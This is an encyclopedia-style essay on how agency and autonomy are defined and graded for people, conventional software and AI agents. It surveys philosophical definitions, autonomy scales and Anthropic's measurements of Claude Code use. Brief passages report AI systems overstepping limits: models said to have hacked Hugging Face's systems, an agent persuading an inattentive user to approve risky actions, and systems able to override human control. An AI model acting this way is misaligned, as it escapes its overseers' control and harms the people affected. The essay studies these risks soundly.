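# Degrees and Dimensions of Agency in People, Conventional Software and Autonomous AI

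## Agents, programs and the idea of grading agency

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than only to be moved by something else or to have effects, and an agent is anything with that capacity. Philosophers, computer scientists and sociologists disagree about what agency requires. Some accounts require a mind with beliefs and desires, while others require little more than a sensor and a switch. Many researchers in these fields now treat agency as a matter of degree, and several hold that the degree can differ across separate dimensions, such as how far an actor works without direction or how far ahead it plans.

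The disagreement arises in practical cases such as a company's monthly pay run. A clerk can do it with timesheets and tax tables. A payroll program can do it by applying rules its designers wrote. An AI system with access to the company's records can also do it, and when a timesheet is missing, it may search the shared calendar, write to the employee's manager and work out the amount from the reply. The staff receive the same pay in each case. Most people would still say that the clerk acted and the program merely ran, but they would probably hesitate to say either of the AI system.

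In *The concept of agency in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Dattathrani and De’ (2022) describe different ways that information systems researchers have compared the agency of people and technology. Some treat the two symmetrically, some give human agency priority, and some attribute agency to neither. Dattathrani and De’ argue that AI requires a finer distinction, one that separates what AI does from both human action and the operation of traditional information systems, which apply rules fixed in advance.

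Six examples cover most of the range:

- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets warm enough.
- A payroll program computes wages and issues payments by fixed rules.
- An image classifier in cancer screening takes a medical image and returns a label, such as "suspicious".
- A language model that only chats produces text in reply to text.
- A coding agent is a language model with tools. It can open files, change them, run the program, read the error messages and try again.
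- A human technician operates the screening equipment and decides what to do about the result.

### Two definitions of an agent

The earliest known use of "agent" in English is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant "a force capable of acting on matter", according to the Oxford English Dictionary as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. In this sense nearly everything has agency, since anything that causes a change acts on something. Some recent writers have moved back towards this broad sense. Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, recommends defining agency by effects rather than intentions, so that people, animals and AI systems can all have it. He adds that agency is more than cause and effect because an agent must be the author of its effects. It is hard to tell how much this requirement excludes, since he allows authorship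 to be impersonal.

Most philosophers in the English-speaking tradition use a much narrower sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces it to Aristotle and Hume; today philosophers associate it above all with Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. On this standard conception, something a person does unintentionally counts as action only through its connection with something they do intentionally. Suppose you switch on a light on purpose and alert a burglar you had no thought of. Alerting him is still your action, because it was the same event as switching on the light or because it resulted from it.

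Doing something on purpose means doing it for a reason, and a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. The technician repeats a scan because she wants a clear image and believes that the patient moved. Davidson's work led to a causal theory, now the standard one, which holds that the desire and the belief must cause her movement in the right way. Later philosophers have mostly given intentions a separate role instead of reducing them to desires and beliefs, but they have kept the link between acting and having reasons.

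By this standard, the technician is an agent, the thermostat and the payroll program are not, and the status of the language models is disputed. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have the necessary beliefs and desires, which excludes cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry considers the theory too demanding for simple organisms if it is meant to cover all agency. It suggests that the theory could instead describe one important kind, intentional agency, alongside more basic kinds.

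The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give a much looser definition in their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. For them, an agent is whatever we can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors to change them. This definition does not require beliefs or desires. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a thermostat qualifies, since it has a sensor and controls a heater. The definition may be too broad, because if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent, including a payroll program.

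So the philosophical definition probably excludes both the payroll program and the coding agent, while the computing definition, read loosely, includes both. Neither definition helps explain how the program and the agent differ.

### Telling an agent from a program

Franklin and Graesser (1996) set out to fill this gap in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*. People who heard about their work on "autonomous agents" kept asking how these differed from ordinary software. After reviewing about a dozen rival definitions, they proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses and acts on that environment over time in pursuit of "its own agenda", and influences what it will sense later through its actions.

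The first condition is that an agent must be in an environment, so whether something counts as an agent depends on its circumstances. On their account, a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room because it can no longer sense anything there. The payroll program can meet this condition if "environment" is defined loosely. The coding agent meets it more easily, with a file system and a command line as its environment.

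Sensing and acting do not separate agents from ordinary programs either. Franklin and Graesser concede that one could describe a payroll program's input as sensing and its output as acting. But they add that an agent needs no one else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. This counts against calling the image classifier an agent, since it needs someone to supply an image and act on the label. It also counts against a chat model whose words have no effect until a person reads them.

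Franklin and Graesser use the phrase "its own agenda" in a weak sense that can include software. An agenda may consist of drives that evolved, as in animals, or of goals that a designer supplied. A coding agent instructed to fix a bug therefore has its own agenda, and so, arguably, does a payroll program. The definition does not address whether a system can have goals that are its own in some deeper sense.

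The two remaining conditions are decisive: an agent's actions must affect what it senses later, and it must keep going over time. This month's payslips do not normally change next month's timesheets, and the payroll program runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. Franklin and Graesser conclude that it is not an agent, and that most ordinary programs fail one or both conditions. The coding agent meets both. When it edits a file, the next test run gives a different result, which determines the next edit, and this cycle repeats many times. The coding agent stops when the job is over, but so do the software agents Franklin and Graesser have in mind, which typically keep running until they stop themselves.

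Many payroll systems, however, store each employee's earnings for the year and use the total to work out the next month's tax, so their output in a way returns as input. Whether this counts depends on whether the stored records belong to the program or to its environment, and the definition does not settle that. The authors acknowledge in advance that any sharp definition of a real-world concept must fail in borderline cases.

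Two programs that do the same task can also differ in whether they are agents. In Franklin and Graesser's view, a spell checker that checks a finished document on request is typically not an agent, while one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might well be. By the same reasoning, a cancer classifier that labels an uploaded image is not an agent, but the same model could become part of one if engineers connected it to a scanner and used its output to determine which image to take next.

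A thermostat meets every condition of Franklin and Graesser's definition, since its action changes the temperature it senses a few minutes later and it keeps running all winter. They place it at the bottom of the range because it has at most two senses, can do only one thing and has "an absurdly simple control structure", while people are at the top, with conflicting drives and many possible actions. They admit that a class that includes both thermostats and people is too large to be of much use, and they propose dividing it by further properties. They list nine properties, four of which every agent has by definition, namely being reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuous in time. The other five (communicating, learning, mobility, flexibility and having a character) may be present or absent in any combination, which gives 32 possible kinds of agent.

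A year earlier, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, had divided the field more simply, into a weak and a stronger notion of agency. The weak notion covers computer systems with autonomy (they operate without direct intervention and have some control over their own actions), social ability (they communicate with other agents), reactivity (they respond to changes in good time) and pro-activeness (they take the initiative towards goals). This excludes the thermostat, if only because it does not communicate with other agents. The stronger notion adds that designers conceive or build the system using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

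The stronger notion needs some restraint, because one can describe nearly anything in mental terms. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. The description is coherent and fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because we already understand the mechanism and have a simpler account. For Wooldridge and Jennings, talk of beliefs is useful only where the mechanical account is missing or too unwieldy to use. Whether the stronger notion applies therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. Wooldridge and Jennings also warn that "agent" might become a "noise" term unless people discuss what it means.

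### Minimum requirements and "agenticness"

Thirty years later Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that something like this has happened. She cites two papers from one prominent AI conference. In one, the agents are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions; in the other, they are systems that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. The word is central to both papers, but their methods have almost nothing in common. Bent worries that researchers therefore cannot compare results, and that the confusion will spread to policy.

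Bent's remedy starts with three minimum requirements that a system must meet. It must make lasting changes to its environment that others can measure. It must be goal-directed, which for Bent includes adapting its goals to circumstances and pursuing them through multi-step plans. And it must keep a representation of the state of its environment that persists across interactions and informs its decisions. Systems that meet all three then receive a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent calls what these levels describe "agenticness". She avoids "agency" because she takes that word to imply intentional and meaningful action within a social or moral framework, and she does not want to claim as much for software.

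Bent, for example, grades a robot vacuum cleaner at the threshold level for environmental interaction, because it has little beyond cameras and bump sensors, and for goals, because it has only one. It reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and a cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it works unattended and returns to its charger. It is weakest on learning, because it does not improve with experience.

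Bent's three requirements exclude more than Franklin and Graesser's conditions do. Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and the static expert systems of earlier decades all fail. The thermostat would also fail, since it plans nothing. The payroll program now fails for a different reason. It changes the world by moving money between accounts, and it may keep good records, but it applies rules where Bent requires adaptive goals and planning. Language models with tools are an edge case in her account, and whether one qualifies depends on how its developers built it. A coding agent that tracks the state of a project and works through a plan would have a good claim to being an agent.

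The table compares the six examples against the four standards. Franklin and Graesser rule on the thermostat, the payroll program and people, and Bent rules on classifiers, simple chatbots and language models with tools. The remaining verdicts come from applying the stated conditions.

| Example | Senses and acts (the 1995 textbook) | Affects its own later input, over time (1996) | Changes its environment, plans and keeps track (2025) | Acts from beliefs and desires (the standard conception) |
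|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payroll program | On a loose reading | No | No | No |
| Image classifier | On a loose reading | No | No | No |
| Chat-only language model | On a loose reading | Doubtful | No, in its simple form | Disputed |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, while a task lasts | Probably, depending on its construction | Disputed |
| Human technician | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Bent wrote for AI systems | Yes |

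Bent's proposal seems inconsistent in two places. She says that static expert systems fall below the minimum partly because they do not learn, yet learning is not one of her three requirements. Her example of threshold-level learning is a document classifier that its operators retrain from time to time, although basic classifiers are not supposed to qualify for any level. These may be slips of presentation, but they suggest that deciding what counts as an agent and grading agents are separate tasks, and that it is easy to mix up their criteria.

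### Threshold, ladder and profile

The proposals so far sort systems in three ways. A threshold separates agents from everything else. A ladder ranks systems on a single scale of agency. A profile rates each system on several dimensions without combining the ratings. Franklin and Graesser's definition sets a threshold. Bent's proposal also sets one, then gives a profile to each system that meets it.

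The sociologist Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, gives a good example of a ladder. He sorts technical objects into five levels by how they perform, whatever their function. Passive objects, such as a hammer, move only when something outside moves them. Semi-active objects, such as a record player, do one thing by themselves. Re-active systems contain feedback loops, as in his example of an adaptive heating system, which is similar to a thermostat. Pro-active systems, such as a car's stability control, start their own programs. Co-operative systems, such as a group of mobile robots, consist of distributed parts that coordinate themselves.

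Rammert illustrates the rising levels of agency with a brake. A simple mechanical brake is a tool. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and adding a measuring instrument and feedback makes it re-active. The brakes of modern high-speed trains are pro-active because they monitor conditions inside and outside the train and begin braking by themselves. If the brakes on different wheels also communicate, the system is co-operative. Rammert thinks the ordinary language of mechanisms is sufficient for the first two levels, and perhaps the third. He would speak of agency only where the parts can behave in more than one way and select their behaviour based on new information.

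The brake example also shows a weakness in the ladder. A coding agent that works alone counts as pro-active, which places it one rung below a set of train brakes that exchange signals, yet few people would say the brakes have more agency. This happens because the levels combine feedback, self-starting and communication with other units. A system can be strong in one of these and weak in another, but a single scale has to rank it by only one.

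Rammert's paper contains a second model, developed with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, that applies to people as well as machines. Its three levels are causality (having an effect), contingency (being able to do otherwise and choose between options) and intentionality (behaviour interpreted or controlled in terms of goals and beliefs), each with lower and higher degrees. On the level of causality, it makes no difference whether a bank clerk or a cash machine hands over the money, and the same is true of the pay run. The difference appears when something irregular happens and the response has to change.

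People do not always act at the top level either. A clerk who counts out banknotes by routine is hardly reflecting on anything, and Rammert, citing Kaufmann, suggests that only about five per cent of what people do would count as action with reflected intentions. The figure can only be rough because there is no agreed way to count actions, but it seems right that people reflect on little of what they do. Comparing a machine with a person therefore means comparing it with someone doing a particular activity, not with people at their most thoughtful.

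Profiles avoid the trouble with the brakes, but they don't allow every pair of systems to be compared. On a ladder, any two systems are either on the same rung or one is higher. With profiles, one system clearly has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A thermostat, once set, runs for years without instructions but plans nothing. A coding agent plans at length but waits for somebody to give it a task. Nobody can say which has more agency without first deciding how much weight to give each dimension. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung endorses this result, and his account does not assume that it always makes sense to ask whether one system has "more" agency than another.

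### Whether agency comes in degrees at all

Grading agency in this way assumes that agency comes in degrees. Aguilar and Buckareff (2015) defend a bold form of that assumption in *A Gradualist Metaphysics of Agency*. They hold that a person and a cat both exhibit intentional agency when they walk or groom themselves, and that both exhibit "a very modest species of (quasi-) agency" when they digest food. On this view, agency diminishes gradually across nature, with no sharp point at which it begins.

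Aguilar and Buckareff call their own position controversial and present the opposing views fairly. Some theorists of action deny that cats are true agents. Others say digestion involves no agency at all, because nobody is really doing anything. That reply makes a good deal of sense, since digestion happens in you, and you cannot choose to start it, try harder at it or give it up. On this view, a system either acts or does not, and a system said to have a "small amount of agency" has none.

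This objection does not rule out grading in general, though, because a property can have a threshold and still come in degrees above it. A patient either has a fever or does not, and some fevers are higher than others. Franklin and Graesser combine a definition that a system either meets or fails with a range inside it from thermostats to people, and Bent does the same with a higher threshold. Someone who believes that digestion involves no agency can agree that a coding agent has more agency than a thermostat, or can deny that either has any and still compare a toddler's agency with an adult's.

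The fever example does not settle how high the threshold for agency should be, and gradualists and Bent disagree about this. A gradualist would say that a chat model or a cancer classifier has a little agency, and would ask how much. Bent holds that the simple versions of both have none of the relevant kind, so the question of degree does not arise. Body temperature determines both whether someone has a fever and how high it is, but agency may not have a single measure like this. If acting for reasons makes something an agent, greater freedom from supervision does not obviously make it more of one. A framework that combines a threshold with degrees therefore needs an account of why the things it grades are degrees of agency and not just other features of agents.

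Some of the argument may be about usefulness more than fact. Russell and Norvig described the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Kapoor and colleagues similarly decline to add another definition and instead collect the factors that lead people to call an AI system more "agentic": a complex environment and complex goals, little supervision by the user, and design features such as planning and tool use. By this standard, a grading is good if it helps people evaluate or supervise a system. That might be enough for an employer deciding how closely to check the pay run, though it will not satisfy a philosopher who wants to know whether the system really acts.

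Three frameworks develop the idea of separate dimensions furthest. Dung proposes five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world without going through someone else), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks and settings in which a system can operate). They chose these with the oversight of AI systems in mind and do not require an agent to have mental states like a person's, so their list has no counterpart to Dung's intentionality. Dattathrani and De’ designed their dimensions to distinguish the agency of people, AI and traditional information systems without privileging any of the three, and they apply them to a technician who uses an AI system to screen patients for early-stage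 breast cancer.

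## Acting without human direction

Bent, Dung and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel all list autonomy as a dimension, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. At least four properties go by that name, and a system can have plenty of one and none of another:

- Unattended running: the system keeps working with no person operating it.
- Self-starting: it begins an activity without anyone prompting it.
- Discretion: it chooses among options that nobody has settled for it beforehand.
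- Learned behaviour: what it does comes from learning more than from what its designers built in.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) report in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that roboticists commonly define autonomy as "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". A payroll program is highly autonomous by this standard, because once a company has set it up, it can process thousands of payslips with nobody watching.

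Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy in a way that is closer to discretion, as the capacity to act without external direction or control, so that a system can work out a series of actions without step-by-step guidance. By this definition, the payroll program has almost no autonomy. Its designers decided in advance how to treat every tax band and every hour of overtime, and if a timesheet is missing, the program stops or applies a default they wrote. An AI system that responds to a missing timesheet by looking in the calendar and writing to the employee's manager has a good deal of discretion, even if someone checks its answer before anyone is paid.

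Dung builds his dimension from the remaining two properties. A system is minimally autonomous if it is self-starting. A television has to be switched on and ChatGPT has to be prompted, but animals act on their own. To be highly autonomous, a system must also rely more on learning about the world and less on built-in knowledge, because a designer who fixes a system's dispositions still largely controls what it does. Cats are highly autonomous, since they pick up new preferences over their lives and do not behave in stereotyped ways.

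Self-starting is hard to define. Many payroll programs run on a timer, on the same day every month, without anyone starting them. It seems odd to say that the person who set the timer years ago is directing the program, though one could call the timer a prompt given in advance. An engineer can also attach a timer to a chat model so that it "starts" every hour. If that is enough for minimal autonomy, then minimal autonomy is easy to add, and we learn little about a system by knowing that it has it.

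A modern image classifier learns from labelled examples which scans to call suspicious, without anyone writing the rule. It therefore scores well on this property even though it never starts acting on its own. Dung would not call it highly autonomous, because his higher level presupposes the lower one. But the company chose the examples and the training method, so it is unclear whether the result counts as the system's own learning or as the company's indirect way of building the behaviour in. Dung's test is whether the system can develop behaviour and goals that its designer did not intentionally give it.

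In her lecture slides *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calls chatbots sold as companions "by no means autonomous". She describes them as a model derived from human culture, a layer of guardrails that the company designs and trains, and a memory for each user. Presumably she means that training shifts the source of a chatbot's behaviour from the programmer to the public's writings and the company's choices, but never to the chatbot itself. Bryson also cites a pilot study in which greater transparency about a humanoid robot made people understand it better and see it as less autonomous. A pilot study is weak evidence, but the result suggests that some of the autonomy people see in a machine comes from not knowing how it works.

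The table gives a rough rating of the six examples on each property.

| Example | Unattended running | Self-starting | Discretion | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High | Yes, when the temperature changes | None | None |
| Payroll program | High | Only by a timer | Close to zero | None |
| Image classifier | Low, if someone supplies each image | No | Very little | High, if training counts |
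| Chat-only language model | Low, since it waits after each reply | No | Some, over what to write | High, if training counts |
| Coding agent | Seconds to hours | Not usually | Considerable | High, if training counts |
| Human technician | High | Yes | Considerable, within the clinic's rules | High |

### From undersea vehicles to driverless cars

Decades before language models existed, Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats it as the origin of later scales. At level 1 the person gets no help from the computer. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it decides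 everything and ignores the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, kept the idea of levels but graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. This is useful because most systems automate some functions much more than others, and a single number would average out those differences. A medical image classifier automates nearly all of the analysis, while a person still gathers the images, decides what happens to the patient and makes sure it is done. A payroll program may depend on clerks to type in the hours and then issue the payments without help.

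The best-known scale is the one the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) uses for driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted it for AI agents in general, replacing the driver with the principal (the person or body the agent acts for).

| Level | Driving (SAE) | AI agents (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | The system acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | One automated system assists the driver | It does one automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest |
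| 2 | Several functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged | It does a range of tasks, but the principal must stay ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | The car drives itself in certain conditions, with the driver ready to take control | It does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | The car drives itself in specific conditions and needs no intervention | It does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them |
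| 5 | The car drives itself in all conditions | It does all tasks without oversight or control |

The adapted scale is less clear than the original because driving is one task and "all driving" has a fairly clear meaning, whereas "all tasks" has no clear meaning unless somebody first lists the tasks. The lower levels of the adapted scale also depend on how many tasks a system can do, while the upper levels depend on how much supervision it needs. A payroll program that does a single task unsupervised therefore belongs at level 1 by number of tasks and near level 4 by supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already have a separate dimension for the range of a system's tasks, so it would probably be cleaner to leave the number of tasks out of this one.

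They think full autonomy, the top of the scale, is undesirable unless the system's possible effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both limited and robustly aligned with what people want. Full autonomy means that the principal has lost control.

### Grading by the user's role or by the program's structure

Feng and colleagues grade an agent only by what its user does, not by a count of tasks. They illustrate each level with the same request, model, tools and computer. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

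- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans the work and does the searching. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a document when asked.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time.
- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
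- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or a signature for a consequential step.
- Level 5, the user as observer. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The names and numbers of the levels can mislead anyone who reads several of these schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and measures, also sets out the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which are named after the AI's role. Their level 2 "consultant" is an AI system that takes part only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is a person at level 3, whom the agent calls on while it runs the project. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) grades software work from AL0 to AL4, while the research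 organisation Epoch AI uses a scale from AL0 to AL5, so "AL4" is the highest level on the first scale and the second-highest on the other.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model's output determines the program's course. At the lowest level, a simple processor, the program just prints the model's output. At the next, a router, the output selects among branches written by a developer. With a tool call, the model picks which function to run and with what inputs. In a multi-step agent, the model also controls whether the program continues and what it does next, though people still decide which functions exist. At the top level, the model writes new code and the program executes it. Mitchell and colleagues assign control at this level to the system alone.

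"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that the risk to people grows as users give an AI system more control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous systems. Its main reason is that a system free to write and run any code could override human control.

The same coding agent can be set to wait for a person to approve every command, or to run commands automatically while the person can still interrupt. None of the scales was written for this exact pair of settings, so the placements below come from applying their wording.

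| Scale | What fixes the level | Approval before every command | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for carrying out actions | Who decides, and whether the computer waits | 5 of 10 | 7 or higher |
| SAE, by analogy | Whether someone must stay ready to take over | 2 | 3, or 4 for a well-defined kind of job |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Number of tasks and need for the principal | 2 | 3 or 4 |
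| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the model's output controls | Top step | Top step |

When the person switches off approvals, the agent's rating changes on four of the scales. Its rating on Mitchell and colleagues' scale stays the same, because the agent writes and runs new code with or without approvals. Their text defines full autonomy slightly more narrowly than their table does, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a closed test environment might belong one level lower. Even then, asking for approval would not change its level.

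There is a case for leaving approval out, because people who have to approve hundreds of commands may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. But an agent whose user reads and rejects commands is plainly under more control than one whose user has gone home, and the ladder can't show that difference.

### Autonomy as a setting

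The coding agent had the same model, tools and files in both columns, and the only difference was one option that a person changed. This illustrates Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy can be a decision of the people who build and deploy an agent, separate from what the agent is able to do. An agent that must consult its user before each step has low autonomy, even if it is very capable, and a weak agent can have high autonomy on a small, well-defined job.

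They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator and processes figures in the background all day without supervision. It has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. For Dung, by contrast, autonomy is one part of agency. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it also has a practical side. If autonomy is only a setting, a company can lower an agent's score on one of Dung's dimensions by changing that setting, and it seems strange that this would make the system less of an agent.

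*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes autonomy as an "emergent characteristic of a deployment" that depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the design of the product. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as more than a property of the model.

If a developer can set the level, an outside body can also certify it. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. Adding a tool would require renewing the certificate. They acknowledge that an agent's level does not always match its risk. For example, a level 5 agent might earn money on its own, while a level 4 agent fails to do so only because it needs someone to click "approve". The level 4 agent would appear safer on a test of unaided success, though in practice the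 two are about equally risky.

The argument has a limit, because an agent may do something other than what the deployer's setting permits. Feng and colleagues ask how to stop an agent whose aims conflict with its user's from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Agents have also acted without anyone's approval. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That is hard to describe as a level of autonomy that OpenAI had selected.

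Measuring an actual agent's level of autonomy also involves its ability. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, scores the code that connects a model to its tools, without running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an easy first check but think it misses how the user and the agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user gives the kind of help typical of level 4, then of level 3, and so on until the agent passes. The level at which it passes is its level of autonomy.

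When developers have built an agent to wait for approval, this test detects that design, because the agent gets stuck if nobody answers. If an agent never waits, the test instead measures how well it performs. A reckless agent that finishes every task alone but gets most of them wrong would receive a low level, even though it runs without any user involvement, which is how Feng and colleagues define autonomy.

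### Autonomy as the hardest task completed

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) treat autonomy as an ability. They wanted to know how complex a task an agent can finish on its own.

Their measure begins with recordings of agents at work. A procedure groups low-level actions, such as single clicks, into steps that each have a goal, and groups those into larger steps. The complexity *k* of a task is the number of smallest steps that it contains. For each *k*, they calculate the success rate SR(*k*), the share of tasks of that complexity that the agent completes. They then choose a required success rate *H*, for example 80 per cent, and define

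Autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* },

the highest complexity at which the agent still succeeds often enough. They call this a "capability boundary". (METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the same general kind, uses the time a human would need in place of the number of steps.)

When they applied this to agents on existing tests, success fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering, where agents do best. In most other fields, the tests contained few tasks of more than six steps, so the scores there provide little evidence about longer work. They sensibly advise that if an agent is unlikely to complete a job such as "implement a reinforcement algorithm" as often as you need, you should split it into smaller parts that the agent can complete.

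However, this definition of autonomy mixes together the difficulty of the task, the agent's reliability and the absence of help. It holds the last of these fixed and so cannot measure it. A coding agent gets the same score whether its owner normally approves every command or none. The definition also does not measure discretion. A payroll program that takes each employee through twelve fixed steps and never fails would have an autonomy of at least twelve, higher than most of the agents in the study.

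The formula also uses the highest *k* at which the agent passes and ignores failures at lower levels. Imagine an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of one-step tasks, 70 per cent of two-step tasks and 82 per cent of three-step tasks. If *H* is 80 per cent, its autonomy is three, even though it is too unreliable to do two-step tasks unsupervised. This may happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues report that agents struggle with finding information and coordinating with others "particularly for simpler tasks". Requiring the agent to pass at every level up to *k* would fix this problem.

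The score also depends on *H*. An employer who can tolerate one failure in two will rate the same agent as more autonomous than an employer who can tolerate one in a hundred. That is reasonable for deciding what to delegate, but readers can learn very little from a score without its threshold.

### How people use a coding agent

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, examined real-world use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Claude.

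Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic warns that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous.

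By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

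These users are raising the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale because they approve actions less often. They are also intervening more often, and a single level cannot represent both changes.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic leaves open whether it stopped at the right moments. These stops reduce the time the agent runs unattended, but deciding to stop is itself a use of discretion, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that asking is in a sense "a form of agency".

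Claude rated each tool call made by other companies' agents for autonomy and risk, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working (8.0) and meeting reminders (7.6) had some of the highest average autonomy ratings, though ordinary scheduled programs have done both jobs for decades. Displaying patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 for autonomy but scored higher for risk than either of those tasks. The autonomy ratings seem to reflect running unattended at least as much as discretion, as one would expect when a single number covers both. Anthropic treats them as comparisons, not precise measurements.

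Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR estimates that one Claude model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while the longest runs lasted only about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic says, the first figure is how long a human would take and the second is how long the model ran, so the gap between them is weak evidence.

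The paper's better evidence is that run lengths grew smoothly across new model releases. Among the company's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That fits the paper's conclusion, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the agent improved and people gave it more freedom as a result. All of the data come from one company's products, mostly from programming, and Claude did much of the classifying.

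### How much of Anthropic's research Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of measurement, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates how much of the company's own AI research and development Claude does, and at what level on a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI has no part in the work at AL0. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involved.

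According to Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work, including the part Claude led, was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. On these figures, Claude collaborated on roughly another two-thirds of the work.

"Leads" is a strong word for AL4, because a person who leads a project ordinarily has some say in what the project is. At AL4 a person still sets the task and supervises it, and choosing the problem is part of AL5. The index therefore shows a large rise in discretion over how to do a task, but no full case of self-starting.

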